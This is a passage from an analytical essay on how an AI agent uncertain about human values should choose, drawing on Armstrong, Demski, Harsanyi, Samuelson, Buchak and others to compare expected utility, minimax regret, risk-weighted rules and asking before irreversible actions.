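Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) makes a similar point with a robot on a row of squares. The robot earns a reward for each turn on the left square under one hypothesis, and for each turn on the right square under the other. If the left hypothesis is slightly more probable, the best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong doesn't think this is a mistake. Someone who cared only about the right square, but thought either hypothesis equally likely to turn out more probable, would endorse the policy in advance because alternating wastes turns in the middle. If returns diminish very slightly and the game has a small chance of ending each turn, however, the best policy is to keep visiting both squares for as long as the game lasts.

 

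The Hold/Build example, though, has no resources to divide. The same action is good under A and terrible under B, so the agent can't protect B by devoting a few resources to it. Armstrong accepts that some pairs of values conflict this way, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. In such cases, small errors in the probabilities can push the result to one extreme or the other.

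Maximizing expected utility doesn't always protect even fragile values. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong considers variables that might be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds. If a necessary variable falls below zero, everything of ordinary value counts for nothing. Suppose the agent knows that one in a hundred candidate variables is necessary, but not which one. Letting any one candidate fall below zero lowers expected value by 1%, so the agent will do it for a gain of slightly more than 1% elsewhere. That trade has a 1% chance of losing everything. Armstrong accepts this, because a rule that never makes such trades can give up unlimited value.

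### Demski's answer

Demski agreed that the argument needs further assumptions, but he was reluctant to make assumptions about resources. He suggested looking at how hypotheses get their probabilities. An agent that learns from human behavior will give high probability only to hypotheses that fit the same data, so those hypotheses should agree about a lot. It should then be hard to do very badly under one while doing well under the others.

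A simple model shows how much agreement would be enough. Suppose an action's score under each rival is a weighted average of its score under the truth, with weight q, and an unrelated score. If the truth has probability w, the total weight on its scores in the mixture is w + (1 − w)q. When w is 0.1, this total exceeds one half if q is above 4/9. If q is 0.8, the total is 0.82, and the action with the highest expected score is guaranteed at least 78% of the best score possible under the truth.

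Demski doubts the model's assumption that the hypotheses agree equally well about every action. He expects them to agree about plans similar to those people have given feedback on, and to differ much more about unfamiliar ones. There are many more unfamiliar plans, so a hard search will probably find some that score extremely well under most hypotheses and terribly under a few. The agent hasn't ruled out those few, which in Demski's phrase "just happen to be out-voted". He concluded that overlap didn't seem "quite helpful enough" but might point in the right direction.

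A commenter on the post replied that an agent would ask before acting if a plan was terrible under even one plausible hypothesis. The agent does have a reason to ask. If it could learn for certain whether A or B was true before choosing between Hold and Build, its expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 instead of 4, so it would give up at most 5.1 units of utility to find out. But Demski is concerned with what happens after the agent has learned everything that is worth the utility it must give up. Some hypotheses may still be indistinguishable on any evidence it can get, and it will then maximize expected utility over those that remain.

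The commenter also suggested that the true values need not be among the hypotheses, as long as some hypothesis would veto whatever the true values would veto. But an expected-value maximizer doesn't give any hypothesis a veto. B, which has a probability of 0.1, rules out Build only if Build is worth less than −80 under B. If Build were worth 1,000 under A, it would have to be worth less than about −9,000 under B for B to rule it out.

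### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

The outcomes in all these cases are catastrophic, but none involves predictable disappointment or avoidable loss. An agent that chooses Build bigger expects 7 and gets 7 on average, and choosing Hold on the same information would average 6 less. When the agent accepts a bad outcome under a hypothesis with probability 0.3, that hypothesis turns out to be true three times in ten, as the agent expected. People disagree about whether the bad results count against the agent.

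Some definitions of catastrophe would not count them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines performance as an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including the designer's own preferences. It again uses two baselines, but here they are the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent and the usually far lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance becomes more catastrophic as it falls from the first toward the second, so a robot that knocks over a vase causes harm but hardly a catastrophe.

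Suppose that the designer shares the agent's correct beliefs and that holding is the same as not deploying the agent. The proof in the previous section shows that the agent's average can't fall below the value of holding, so its performance is never catastrophic on this definition. This is true even of the agent that builds with a 94% chance of disaster, since its average is 13 and holding would give it 1.

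## Whether to judge an agent by its expectation or by the result

Under the ex ante standard, a choice is right if no other choice had a higher expected value on the evidence available at the time. Under the ex post standard, it is right if no other choice would have turned out better under the true values. Mongin and Pivato (2018) make the same distinction in welfare economics, where people's preferences can change when they learn how an uncertain matter turned out.

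### Choosing without the facts

The best argument for the ex ante standard is that nobody can follow the ex post one. Philosophers test this with a case from Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) take it as obvious that rescuers who don't know where the miners are ought to block neither. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine.

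The rescuers also know that blocking neither shaft is not the best choice given the facts, because blocking one of them would save everybody. So the ex post standard can't be repaired by telling them to aim at whatever is *probably* best given the facts, since the probability that blocking neither is best is zero. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the example of a driver at a blind country intersection. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best, but no sensible driver does it. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same, and speeding through might be fine. The driver has to consider how bad the bad case is, and expected value includes that.

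The same thing can happen with value hypotheses. In the Hold/Build example, the careful version of the plan is worth 9 under A and 0 under B. Build beats it under A and Hold beats it under B, so it is never the best choice given the facts. Yet it has a higher expected value than either Build or Hold.

In a similar case from Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill can give her patient a drug that will partly cure his skin complaint. Of her two other drugs, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Michael Zimmerman values the partial cure at 40, the full cure at 50 and death at −100, so each of the risky drugs has an expected value of −25. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong. A conscientious Jill would give the partial cure even though she knows one of the other drugs is better, so, he reasons,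 the right act can't be defined as the one with the best actual result. He concludes that people ought to do whatever has the highest expected value on their evidence.

Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, replies that Zimmerman's argument would also defeat expected value. She imagines a doctor, Harry, who can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose one of two treatments. The worst result is −30 without treatment, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. Harry has no probabilities for the results, but a reliable colleague tells him that leaving the tremor alone does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still leave it alone to avoid the terrible outcomes. If so, by Zimmerman's argument the right standard would be to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and some rule that needs even less information could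 then replace that one.

Smith's objection shows that Jill's case can't establish expected value as the one true standard. But it has less force against the agent in this debate, because Harry lacks probabilities, whereas an agent with a correct prior and likelihood always has them.

### Outcome bias

Many people agree that a decision maker's luck shouldn't count but still let it affect their judgment. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from −3 to 3. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the students were given the same probabilities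 both times.

Money gambles gave the same result. A man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to matter. Seven said no, but their ratings still depended on it.

The original heart-operation test used only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings of the decision between good and bad endings was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64.

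These findings are a reason to distrust the feeling that an agent must have reasoned badly because something terrible happened. They don't settle whether the result matters in other ways, such as in deciding which agents to build.

### A policy that both hypotheses would endorse

Armstrong's robot, which stays permanently on whichever square is slightly more likely to carry the reward, is close to the most extreme application of the ex ante standard. In his example, "reward on the left" has a probability of 50.1% and "reward on the right" has 49.9%, and the robot can't learn anything more. It therefore gets no reward if the right-hand hypothesis is true, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Armstrong grants that this feels wrong. He argues in defense that someone who cares only about the right square would have agreed to the policy in advance, a claim that is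 easier to assess with numbers.

Suppose the game lasts 100 turns, starts on a middle square between the two, and the person must agree to a policy before anyone knows which hypothesis the evidence will favor. If the evidence is equally likely to favor either one, a robot that follows the favorite gives the person 100 turns half the time and none the other half, or 50 on average. A robot that spends half the game on each side loses one turn crossing the middle, so the person gets 49.5. A robot that shuttles without stopping spends half its time in the middle, so the person gets only 25.

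Correct probabilities make the bargain slightly better, because the evidence then favors the true hypothesis a little more often than not. If the right-hand hypothesis is true, its supporter can expect 50.1 turns. If the evidence were strong enough to move the odds to 90 to 10 in either direction, the supporter could expect 90 turns.

The advantage over a single switch is very small, and someone might give up half a turn to be sure of getting about fifty. That person values each extra turn less than the one before, so a reward of 1 for every turn misdescribes what they want. Armstrong's argument works only if the hypotheses already include people's attitudes to getting all or nothing.

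It also requires each hypothesis to have the same chance of being the favorite. Armstrong expects this to fail for human values, because the proxies an AI system considers are usually too simple, and any penalty on complexity makes the true hypothesis less probable. If the right-hand hypothesis were true but had a one-in-ten chance of being the favorite, its supporter would expect 10 turns from the robot's policy and 49.5 from an even split. In that case, Armstrong says, designers should make the true hypothesis more probable or, as a second best, force the robot to treat the hypotheses more evenly.

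The two rewards must also be equally easy to earn. If the left square gave a reward of 2 per turn, the robot would go left unless the right-hand hypothesis had a probability above two thirds. If the evidence never moved the probabilities further than 50.1% to 49.9%, the robot would always go left, and the right square's supporter would refuse the policy. Armstrong suggests rescaling the hypotheses so that none dominates just because it is easy to satisfy, though he notes that every standard method of rescaling adds small distortions. If the 2 correctly reflects how much the left square matters, the robot's policy still has the highest expected value, but it loses the unanimous support that made it attractive.

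Unanimous support doesn't prevent harm, either. In another version, Armstrong adds a square worth 1.5 under the left-hand hypothesis and −0.1 under the right-hand one, and another with these values reversed. The robot picks the first. If the right-hand hypothesis is true, its supporter ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing. But this person, too, would have agreed in advance, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7 per turn, and the original squares were worth 0.5.

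### The people who live with the result

The supporters in Armstrong's argument stand for hypotheses, only one of which is true. If B is true and the agent builds, everyone affected gets −50. Nobody receives the 10 that Build would have been worth under A, so it doesn't compensate them.

Economists have argued about a similar average since 1955, when John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem. Suppose that every person's preferences over gambles, and those of a moral observer, satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, as d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) recount in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. That sum is the mixture if we replace people with value hypotheses and use their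 probabilities as weights.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem. If two people equally want a good that can't be divided, the sum of their utilities is the same whether the first gets it, the second gets it, or a coin decides. Many people think tossing the coin is better because it gives both a fair chance. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994), Amartya Sen developed the criticism, and Harsanyi replied to it in 1975.

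Armstrong's robot would lose little by flipping Diamond's coin, since choosing a side at random has an expected value of 50 turns, against 50.1 for going left. The flip would also give the right-hand hypothesis an even chance of being acted on. An exact maximizer would still refuse to flip. One can defend the refusal by saying that the evidence has already served as the coin, since it could have favored either side.

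A coin toss can give two people equal chances and still leave them with unequal results. Suppose one coin decides which of two people gets 1 while the other gets 0, and another decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each person has an even chance of 1 under both coins, so neither has a reason to prefer either coin. But the first coin always produces an unequal result, while the second always produces an equal one. A judge who values equality therefore has to look at the results as well as at each person's expectation. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* sides with Harsanyi. It applies his theorem to the utility function of a future AI system and argues that an intuition in favor of an equality term is less trustworthy than the axioms it conflicts with.

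Fairness between hypotheses is a strange goal if exactly one of them is true, because no one loses when the robot achieves nothing under a false hypothesis. Fairness makes more sense if half of humanity wants the left square and half wants the right. A robot that stays left forever then gives half the people nothing, and an agent that treated their disagreement as its own uncertainty would overlook this.

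Statisticians have a different way to protect the people who live under an unlucky hypothesis. Regret is the gap between what a rule achieves under a hypothesis and the best that any available choice could achieve there. A Bayesian wants the lowest average regret, which is the same as the highest expected value. A statistician who uses minimax regret wants the smallest worst case, and for that needs no prior. Here are the regrets for three of the rules in the Hold/Build example, judged before the agent asks for approval:

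| Rule | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true | Average at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build after a yes, Hold after a no | 0.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Always Hold | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Always Build | 0 | 51 | 25.5 | 51 |

The first rule is the best of these on both measures. However, a rule that builds with probability of about 0.68 after a yes answer, and otherwise holds, cuts the worst case to about 3.5. Its average value is about 2.0, compared with 2.5 for the Bayesian agent, so it gives up about 0.5 on average in exchange for a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true.

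Minimax regret can also recommend one action before the agent hears the answer and another afterward. Beforehand, the best plain rule was to build after a yes. But if the agent applies minimax regret only after hearing a yes, and ignores the evidence the yes gives about A and B, the worst regret is 9 for Hold and 51 for Build, so between the two plain actions it will hold.

Judging by the worst case is more attractive when people can't agree on one probability. *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty* (2024), a set of lecture slides on medical decisions, notes that a credible estimate of a patient's chance of a cure may be a range such as "20 to 40 percent". Suppose that, after the yes, people can say only that the probability of B is between 5% and 20%. The expected value of Build is then between −2 and 7. Someone who wants the best worst case will choose Hold, which is worth 1 for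 certain. Someone who wants the smallest worst regret will choose Build, because its expected value is at most 3 below Hold's, while Hold's could be 6 below Build's. So people who reject a single expected value still have to choose between these two rules.

### What one catastrophe shows about the prior

A bad result can be evidence that the agent's beliefs were wrong, even though it doesn't make a good choice bad. Baron and Hershey accept this. In their experiments, the judges had all the information the decision maker had, so the outcome should not have affected their evaluations. In real life, a judge often doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and a bad outcome is then reasonable evidence of a bad decision.

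Suppose the designers think the agent's prior is equally likely to be right or wrong. Building carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if the prior is right and a 50% risk if it is wrong. The agent builds and a catastrophe follows. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prior is wrong is now 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83. This probability depends a good deal on what other evidence the designers have.

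| What the designers learn | Probability if the prior is right | Probability if it is wrong | Probability afterwards that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, one catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| One decision, no catastrophe | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Ten decisions, exactly one catastrophe | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ten decisions, at least one catastrophe | 0.65 | 0.999 | 0.61 |

Someone who hears only about the failure (the last row) should be much less sure than someone who watched a single decision fail. Baron and Hershey remark that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, so many real judges hear only about failures.

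The ten decisions must be able to fail independently, which they can't if they all depend on one fact about human values. If B is true, every copy of the agent that builds will meet the same catastrophe. A catastrophe may also prevent any later decisions, so the long run that would test the prior may never happen.

How much the designers doubted the prior beforehand also matters. If they gave only a 1% probability to its being wrong, one catastrophe would raise that to about 5%. Whatever the alternative, one catastrophe can multiply the odds against the prior by at most ten, because the probability of a catastrophe under the prior was already one in ten. For an agent that builds while expecting a 94% chance of disaster, the limit is about 1.06, so a disaster is almost no evidence against its beliefs.

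People don't reliably make this sort of inference. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students considered letting a classmate gamble for them on drawing a red card. The classmate first drew from a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix of colors, then from an ordinary deck with equal numbers of red and black. A red card from the mystery deck was a reason to stay with it and a black card was a reason to switch, so switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them after the wins, and 12 of 29 became less willing after the losses.

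### Whose expectation counts

The ex ante standard can give the agent and its designers different answers if they have different evidence. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that B deserves a probability of 0.1, as the agent believes, or 0.5. Their probability for B is then 0.3, so they value Build at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, while the agent values it at 4. The designers should stop the agent, even if they can't find a mistake in its reasoning. They should let it build only if they are at least 87.5% confident in its prior.

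When the designers trust the agent's prior and likelihood, they have good reason to let it act on evidence they haven't seen. At even odds on A and B, they would hold if they were choosing themselves, but they would prefer the policy "build after a yes, hold after a no" to always holding. So they should accept a choice that looks bad to them if they know it came from a rule they would have endorsed.

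The designers may also know something that the agent doesn't. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who knows which shaft the miners are in and tells the rescuer, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuer, which is hard to explain if the rescuer's "ought" concerns only the rescuer's own evidence. Adding a second sense of "ought" that depends on all the facts doesn't solve the problem. Advice from someone who knows more than the rescuer about how the water will flow, but doesn't know where the miners are, would fit neither sense.

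Whatever the right account of "ought", a Bayesian agent has a practical reason to listen to a better-informed adviser, because it will give up some utility to learn which hypothesis is true. But it must believe that the adviser knows more. Kolodny and MacFarlane note that someone with good reason to think an adviser malevolent may even treat the advice as evidence for the opposite.

The people the agent affects can also have different beliefs. Armstrong assumes that the supporters of both hypotheses agree on each side's chance of coming out ahead. Mongin and Pivato point out that Harsanyi's theorems extend badly to Leonard Savage's framework, in which probabilities are subjective and can therefore differ between people. Suppose the left square's supporter is 90% sure that the evidence will favor the left, and the right square's supporter is 90% sure that it will favor the right. Both will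 vote for a robot that follows the evidence, since each expects 90 turns from it and only 49.5 from an even split. At least one of them is badly mistaken, and they agree on the policy only because they disagree about the evidence. Designers who want to justify an agent's choices by the consent of the people affected would have to check that those people share probabilities.

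## Choices that are made once and cannot be undone

Build is worth 4 on average, but the people affected get either 10 or −50. Over many similar choices the results would average about 4, but a choice that shapes humanity's future may come only once. Someone who accepts every probability and value in the table could still ask why an average should settle a single choice, which challenges premise 4, that expected value is the right standard.

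### The long-run defence

Suppose an agent faces a thousand choices like Hold/Build, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of disaster. If it always builds, its total will average 4,000 and will fall between 2,900 and 5,100 about 19 times in 20. Always holding gives 1,000, so the policy with the higher average will almost certainly have the higher total too.

This defence works only if the choices are independent. If they all depend on whether B is true, an agent that always builds has a one-in-ten chance of losing 50,000.

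The agent must also survive its losses. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, gives the example of a startup that has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing. The expected return is twice the stake, but an investor who invests everything in such a startup ten times in a row goes bankrupt unless all ten succeed, which has a probability of about one in ten million.

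Even when a choice is repeated many times, the long-run average may not justify what people think it does. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), describes offering lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept a hundred such bets. His reasoning is easy to follow, since a hundred bets win $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

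Samuelson proved that the colleague could not refuse one bet, accept a hundred, and also maximize expected utility, as he claimed to. Suppose he would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach along the way. After 99 bets he would then refuse the hundredth, so an offer of a hundred bets is equivalent to an offer of 99. He would refuse the 99th for the same reason, and so on down to the first. A hundred bets make a loss less likely than one bet does, but raise the largest possible loss to $10,000.

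Samuelson thought the colleague would have been helped by a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which spread the original risk more thinly. Insurers similarly make each owner safer by dividing the risk among more owners. Nobody can divide a single choice about humanity's future into a hundred small independent ones.

The theorem depends on the colleague refusing the bet at every level of wealth, as Samuelson warned in a footnote. Later economists found expected-utility maximizers who refuse one bet but accept a large enough number. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) finds the opposite for people who become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer, as economists usually assume. In one of its examples, a person needs $401 in wealth to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven, since eleven losses would cost $1,100.

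Samuelson's proof assumes expected utility, so it can't persuade somebody who doubts expected utility. But it does show that a defender of expected utility shouldn't rely on repetition, since if Build is the right choice a thousand times in a row, that must be because it is the right choice each time.

### A defence that needs no repetition

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied such a defence in the 1940s. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down some conditions, or axioms:

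- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then a lottery that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z is at least as good as one that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z.

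The textbook adds a fifth axiom, Reduction, under which only the final probabilities matter, however many stages a lottery has. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they choose among lotteries as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. None of the axioms involves repeated choices, so the result covers one-time choices too.

The argument depends mostly on the independence axiom. Suppose there is an even chance that a storm will wreck the site tonight, in which case Hold and Build lead to the same outcome. If the storm misses, the agent faces the original choice. According to the axiom, the storm should not change which option the agent prefers, because the options differ only if it misses.

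Many people break this axiom. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which the textbook presents with an urn of 80 red, 19 green and 1 blue balls, people make two choices:

| Choice | Option | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A1 | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| First | B1 | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| Second | A2 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Second | B2 | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

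Many people take B1 in the first choice, because they will probably get nothing with either option, and A2 in the second, because its payoff is certain. But the two choices differ only in what a red ball pays, and within each choice a red ball pays the same under both options. Independence therefore requires people who take B1 to take B2 as well. No way of assigning utilities to the sums of money gives both B1 and A2 the higher expected utility in their respective choices.

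The usual reply is that people who violate the axioms can end up with less than they could have had. For example, someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X may pay a penny for each swap and end up back where they started. A person who foresees the whole sequence will stop before that happens, but the textbook describes another sequence in which even this person pays a penny for nothing. It reports that similar arguments work against almost all violations.

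Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that obeying the axioms ensures only that an agent maximizes some utility function, which could be one that leads it to kill everyone. So the axioms can support premise 4 but not premise 1.

### Caution inside the utility function

If the axioms hold, the figure of −50 has a definite meaning. When Hold is worth 1 and a successful Build is worth 10, the disaster is worth −50 to someone who would accept at most a 15% chance of it to try for that success instead of choosing Hold.

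Someone who would accept at most a 5% chance of disaster values the disaster at −170, since 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−170) = 1. Build is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−170) = −8, so the person will hold. This caution is compatible with maximizing expected utility, whether the choice is made once or a thousand times.

On this reading, nobody who obeys the axioms can agree that the disaster is worth −50 and still object that a 10% chance of it is too high. They can object if the −50 came from somewhere else. For example, an agent that learned its values from people's ratings of outcomes might know how bad people think a disaster is without knowing how much risk they would take to avoid it. In that case the agent has the wrong utilities, and its designers should correct them. Value hypotheses add a complication, because the disaster happens if B is true and the success happens if A is true. Someone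 must already be willing to weigh B's losses against A's gains to say which gambles are acceptable.

Diminishing returns are the most familiar reason for caution. An investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would put one ninth of their wealth into the textbook's startup. They would never invest everything, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

The textbook argues that this isn't an attitude to risk, since somebody might value every extra pound equally and still dislike gambling. It solves the problem by including the risk in the outcome. Losing in B2 then means "£0 after taking an avoidable risk", which is worse than plain £0, so the common answers to Allais's puzzle no longer conflict with expected utility.

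If the description of an outcome can include anything, every behavior will fit some set of desires, so the principle of maximizing expected utility rules out nothing by itself. Allowing such descriptions also undermines von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility. Suppose a mother values using a fair coin toss to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Then the outcome "Ben gets the treat, and nobody left it to chance" differs from the outcome in which he wins the toss. The method requires a lottery that has the first outcome as a prize, but no such lottery is possible, because it would leave the treat to chance.

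### Rules that are cautious by design

Other people put the caution in the rule itself. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes starting with the worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. With two outcomes,

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the best outcome. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to a good outcome that isn't certain. Build is then worth −50 + 0.81 × 60 = −1.4, and the agent holds.

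A still more cautious agent judges each action by the hypothesis under which it does worst. That gives −50 for Build and 1 for Hold, so this agent holds too. The rules differ in how they respond when B becomes less likely:

| Rule | Hold | Build if B has probability 0.1 | Build if 0.05 | Build if one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10.0 |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | 1 | −1.4 | 4.15 | 10.0 |
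| Worst hypothesis | 1 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

With r(p) = p², Buchak's rule values a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries. Samuelson's colleague is offered a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. The worse of two flips is a loss three times out of four, so one bet is worth 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100 = −$25 to him, and he refuses. A hundred bets are worth about $4,150, because two long runs of bets rarely differ much, and he accepts. The rule also agrees with the common answers to Allais's puzzle.

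The rule therefore supports the feeling that a single choice calls for more caution. The agent holds when it faces Hold/Build once. But by the same rule, committing to a thousand independent plans is worth about 3,700, and holding every time is worth 1,000, so the agent builds them all. If the thousand plans all depend on whether B is true, the agent holds.

The drawback of this rule is that the agent can act against its own plans. Suppose B has a probability of 0.07, so that Build is worth 1.9 under this rule and the agent builds. Now add the even chance of a storm that leaves both options worth 0. Before the storm, building if the storm misses is worth −1.3 and holding is worth 0.25, so the agent plans to hold. But if the storm misses, it will want to build. It would give up some utility beforehand to lock the plan in, although an agent that could stick to its plan would get the same result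 without giving anything up.

The agent may also turn down free evidence. Keep the probability of B at 0.07, without the storm, and suppose that a free test is equally likely to raise it to 0.09 or lower it to 0.05. The agent would hold after the bad news and build after the good news. Before the test, it values looking and then acting on the result at 0.5, and building without looking at 1.9, so it prefers not to look. Neth (2025), citing Buchak, explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that such agents give special weight to the risk that evidence will mislead them. An expected-utility maximizer would build after either result, so it has no reason to avoid the test. It seems odd for a rule meant to encourage caution to recommend refusing free evidence before an irreversible step.

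Judging by the worst hypothesis has a different problem, which is that it ignores probabilities. Suppose that under one hypothesis, with a probability of one in a million, holding is worth −100 and dismantling everything is worth −99. Under all the others, holding is worth a million and dismantling is worth nothing. The rule favors dismantling, which gains one point if the unlikely hypothesis is true and loses a million otherwise. It would still favor dismantling however much more holding was worth under the other hypotheses.

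Armstrong objects to worst-case rules because a worst-case agent must treat every variable as necessary to everything of value, even when only one of many is. If one variable has already failed, the agent will give up almost all ordinary value for an infinitesimal chance of restoring it.

He would rather build any good reason for caution into the mixture, though he says he hasn't fully proved that this always does as well. If someone points out that maximizing the mixture would cause a particular problem, the designers can ask how bad it is and what they would give up to avoid it, then change the utilities accordingly. If a theorem limits how badly a worst-case rule can do, they can use that theorem to design a better mixture.

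This reply is convincing when the designers can say what they are afraid of, but less so when they suspect that their probabilities are wrong and don't know in which direction. Armstrong thinks the mixture can tolerate somewhat wrong weights, however. A worst-case rule doesn't use the weights, so errors in them don't affect it, though a missing hypothesis still can. Armstrong concedes that the simpler rule might be safer in practice if designers are too clever in writing down their preferences.

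Worst-case reasoning is also appropriate against an opponent. A driver crossing a minefield shouldn't treat the mines as randomly placed if the enemy has guessed which route looks safest. The best response is to choose a route at random, with the probabilities that do best against the enemy's best placement of mines. The people who supply evidence about human values could be opponents, though the values themselves normally aren't.

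### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Weighting hypotheses by probability makes expected utility more flexible than a worst-case rule, but it can also lead to extreme choices. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one in a billion to a hypothesis under which some strange action is worth a trillion. That hypothesis alone adds 1,000 to the action's expected value. The agent will take the action even if it is worth −50 under both A and B, which is the value the people affected will almost certainly get.

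It is tempting to reply that an agent should choose whatever will probably leave people better off. Samuelson considered this rule and showed that it can go round in circles. Take three options:

- X gives +1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise −100.
- Y gives 0 for certain.
- Z gives −1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise +100.

X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But Z beats X about 74% of the time, losing only when X gives +1 and Z gives −1. The rule also recommends a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept.

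Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has a problem with small chances of enormous prizes. Their argument starts with a very good outcome that is certain. Reducing its probability by 1% while making the prize enormously better looks like an improvement, and this step can be repeated. After a thousand steps the probability is about one in 23,000, and more steps can make it arbitrarily small. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the tiny chance of a gigantic prize must be better than the certain good outcome.

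A theory can accept this conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. It can deny that every step is an improvement, which they call timid because it means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it can give up transitivity. Buchak's rule doesn't avoid this choice. With r(p) = p², it gives a one-in-a-billion chance a weight of one in a billion billion, but a large enough prize still outweighs everything else.

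Many people prefer to put an upper limit on utility, which satisfies the axioms but makes the agent timid. If the limit is 1,000, a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize adds at most 0.000001 to expected utility. But an agent that already has 999 for certain will refuse any gamble with more than a 0.1% chance of dropping to 0, however large the prize. That may seem the lesser evil for a single choice about humanity's future. However, the designers' choice of limit determines how much of a possible future the agent will ignore, and the evidence about A and B may be little help in choosing it.

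### Asking first

An agent that can learn more before acting has another reason for caution, even without a special rule. Knowing for certain whether A or B is true would raise its expected value from 4 to 9.1. If asking reduces that value by 0.5, asking first has an expected value of 8.6.

Irreversibility matters here because the agent can still build after holding, but can't go back to holding after it builds. If the answer will arrive without anyone asking, waiting for it is worth 9.1 minus the loss from the delay. If the agent could build, discover that B was true and undo everything without loss, it would have little reason to ask first.

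I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's choice. The agent can still do what it would have done without the information, and it changes its mind only when the evidence makes another option look better. Neth explains that the proof assumes that learning leaves the agent's options and utilities unchanged, that the agent maximizes expected utility, and that it is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent that is not fully certain of its own updating will sometimes do better to refuse free evidence. Such doubt seems reasonable for any physical system, and exact updating is often computationally intractable.

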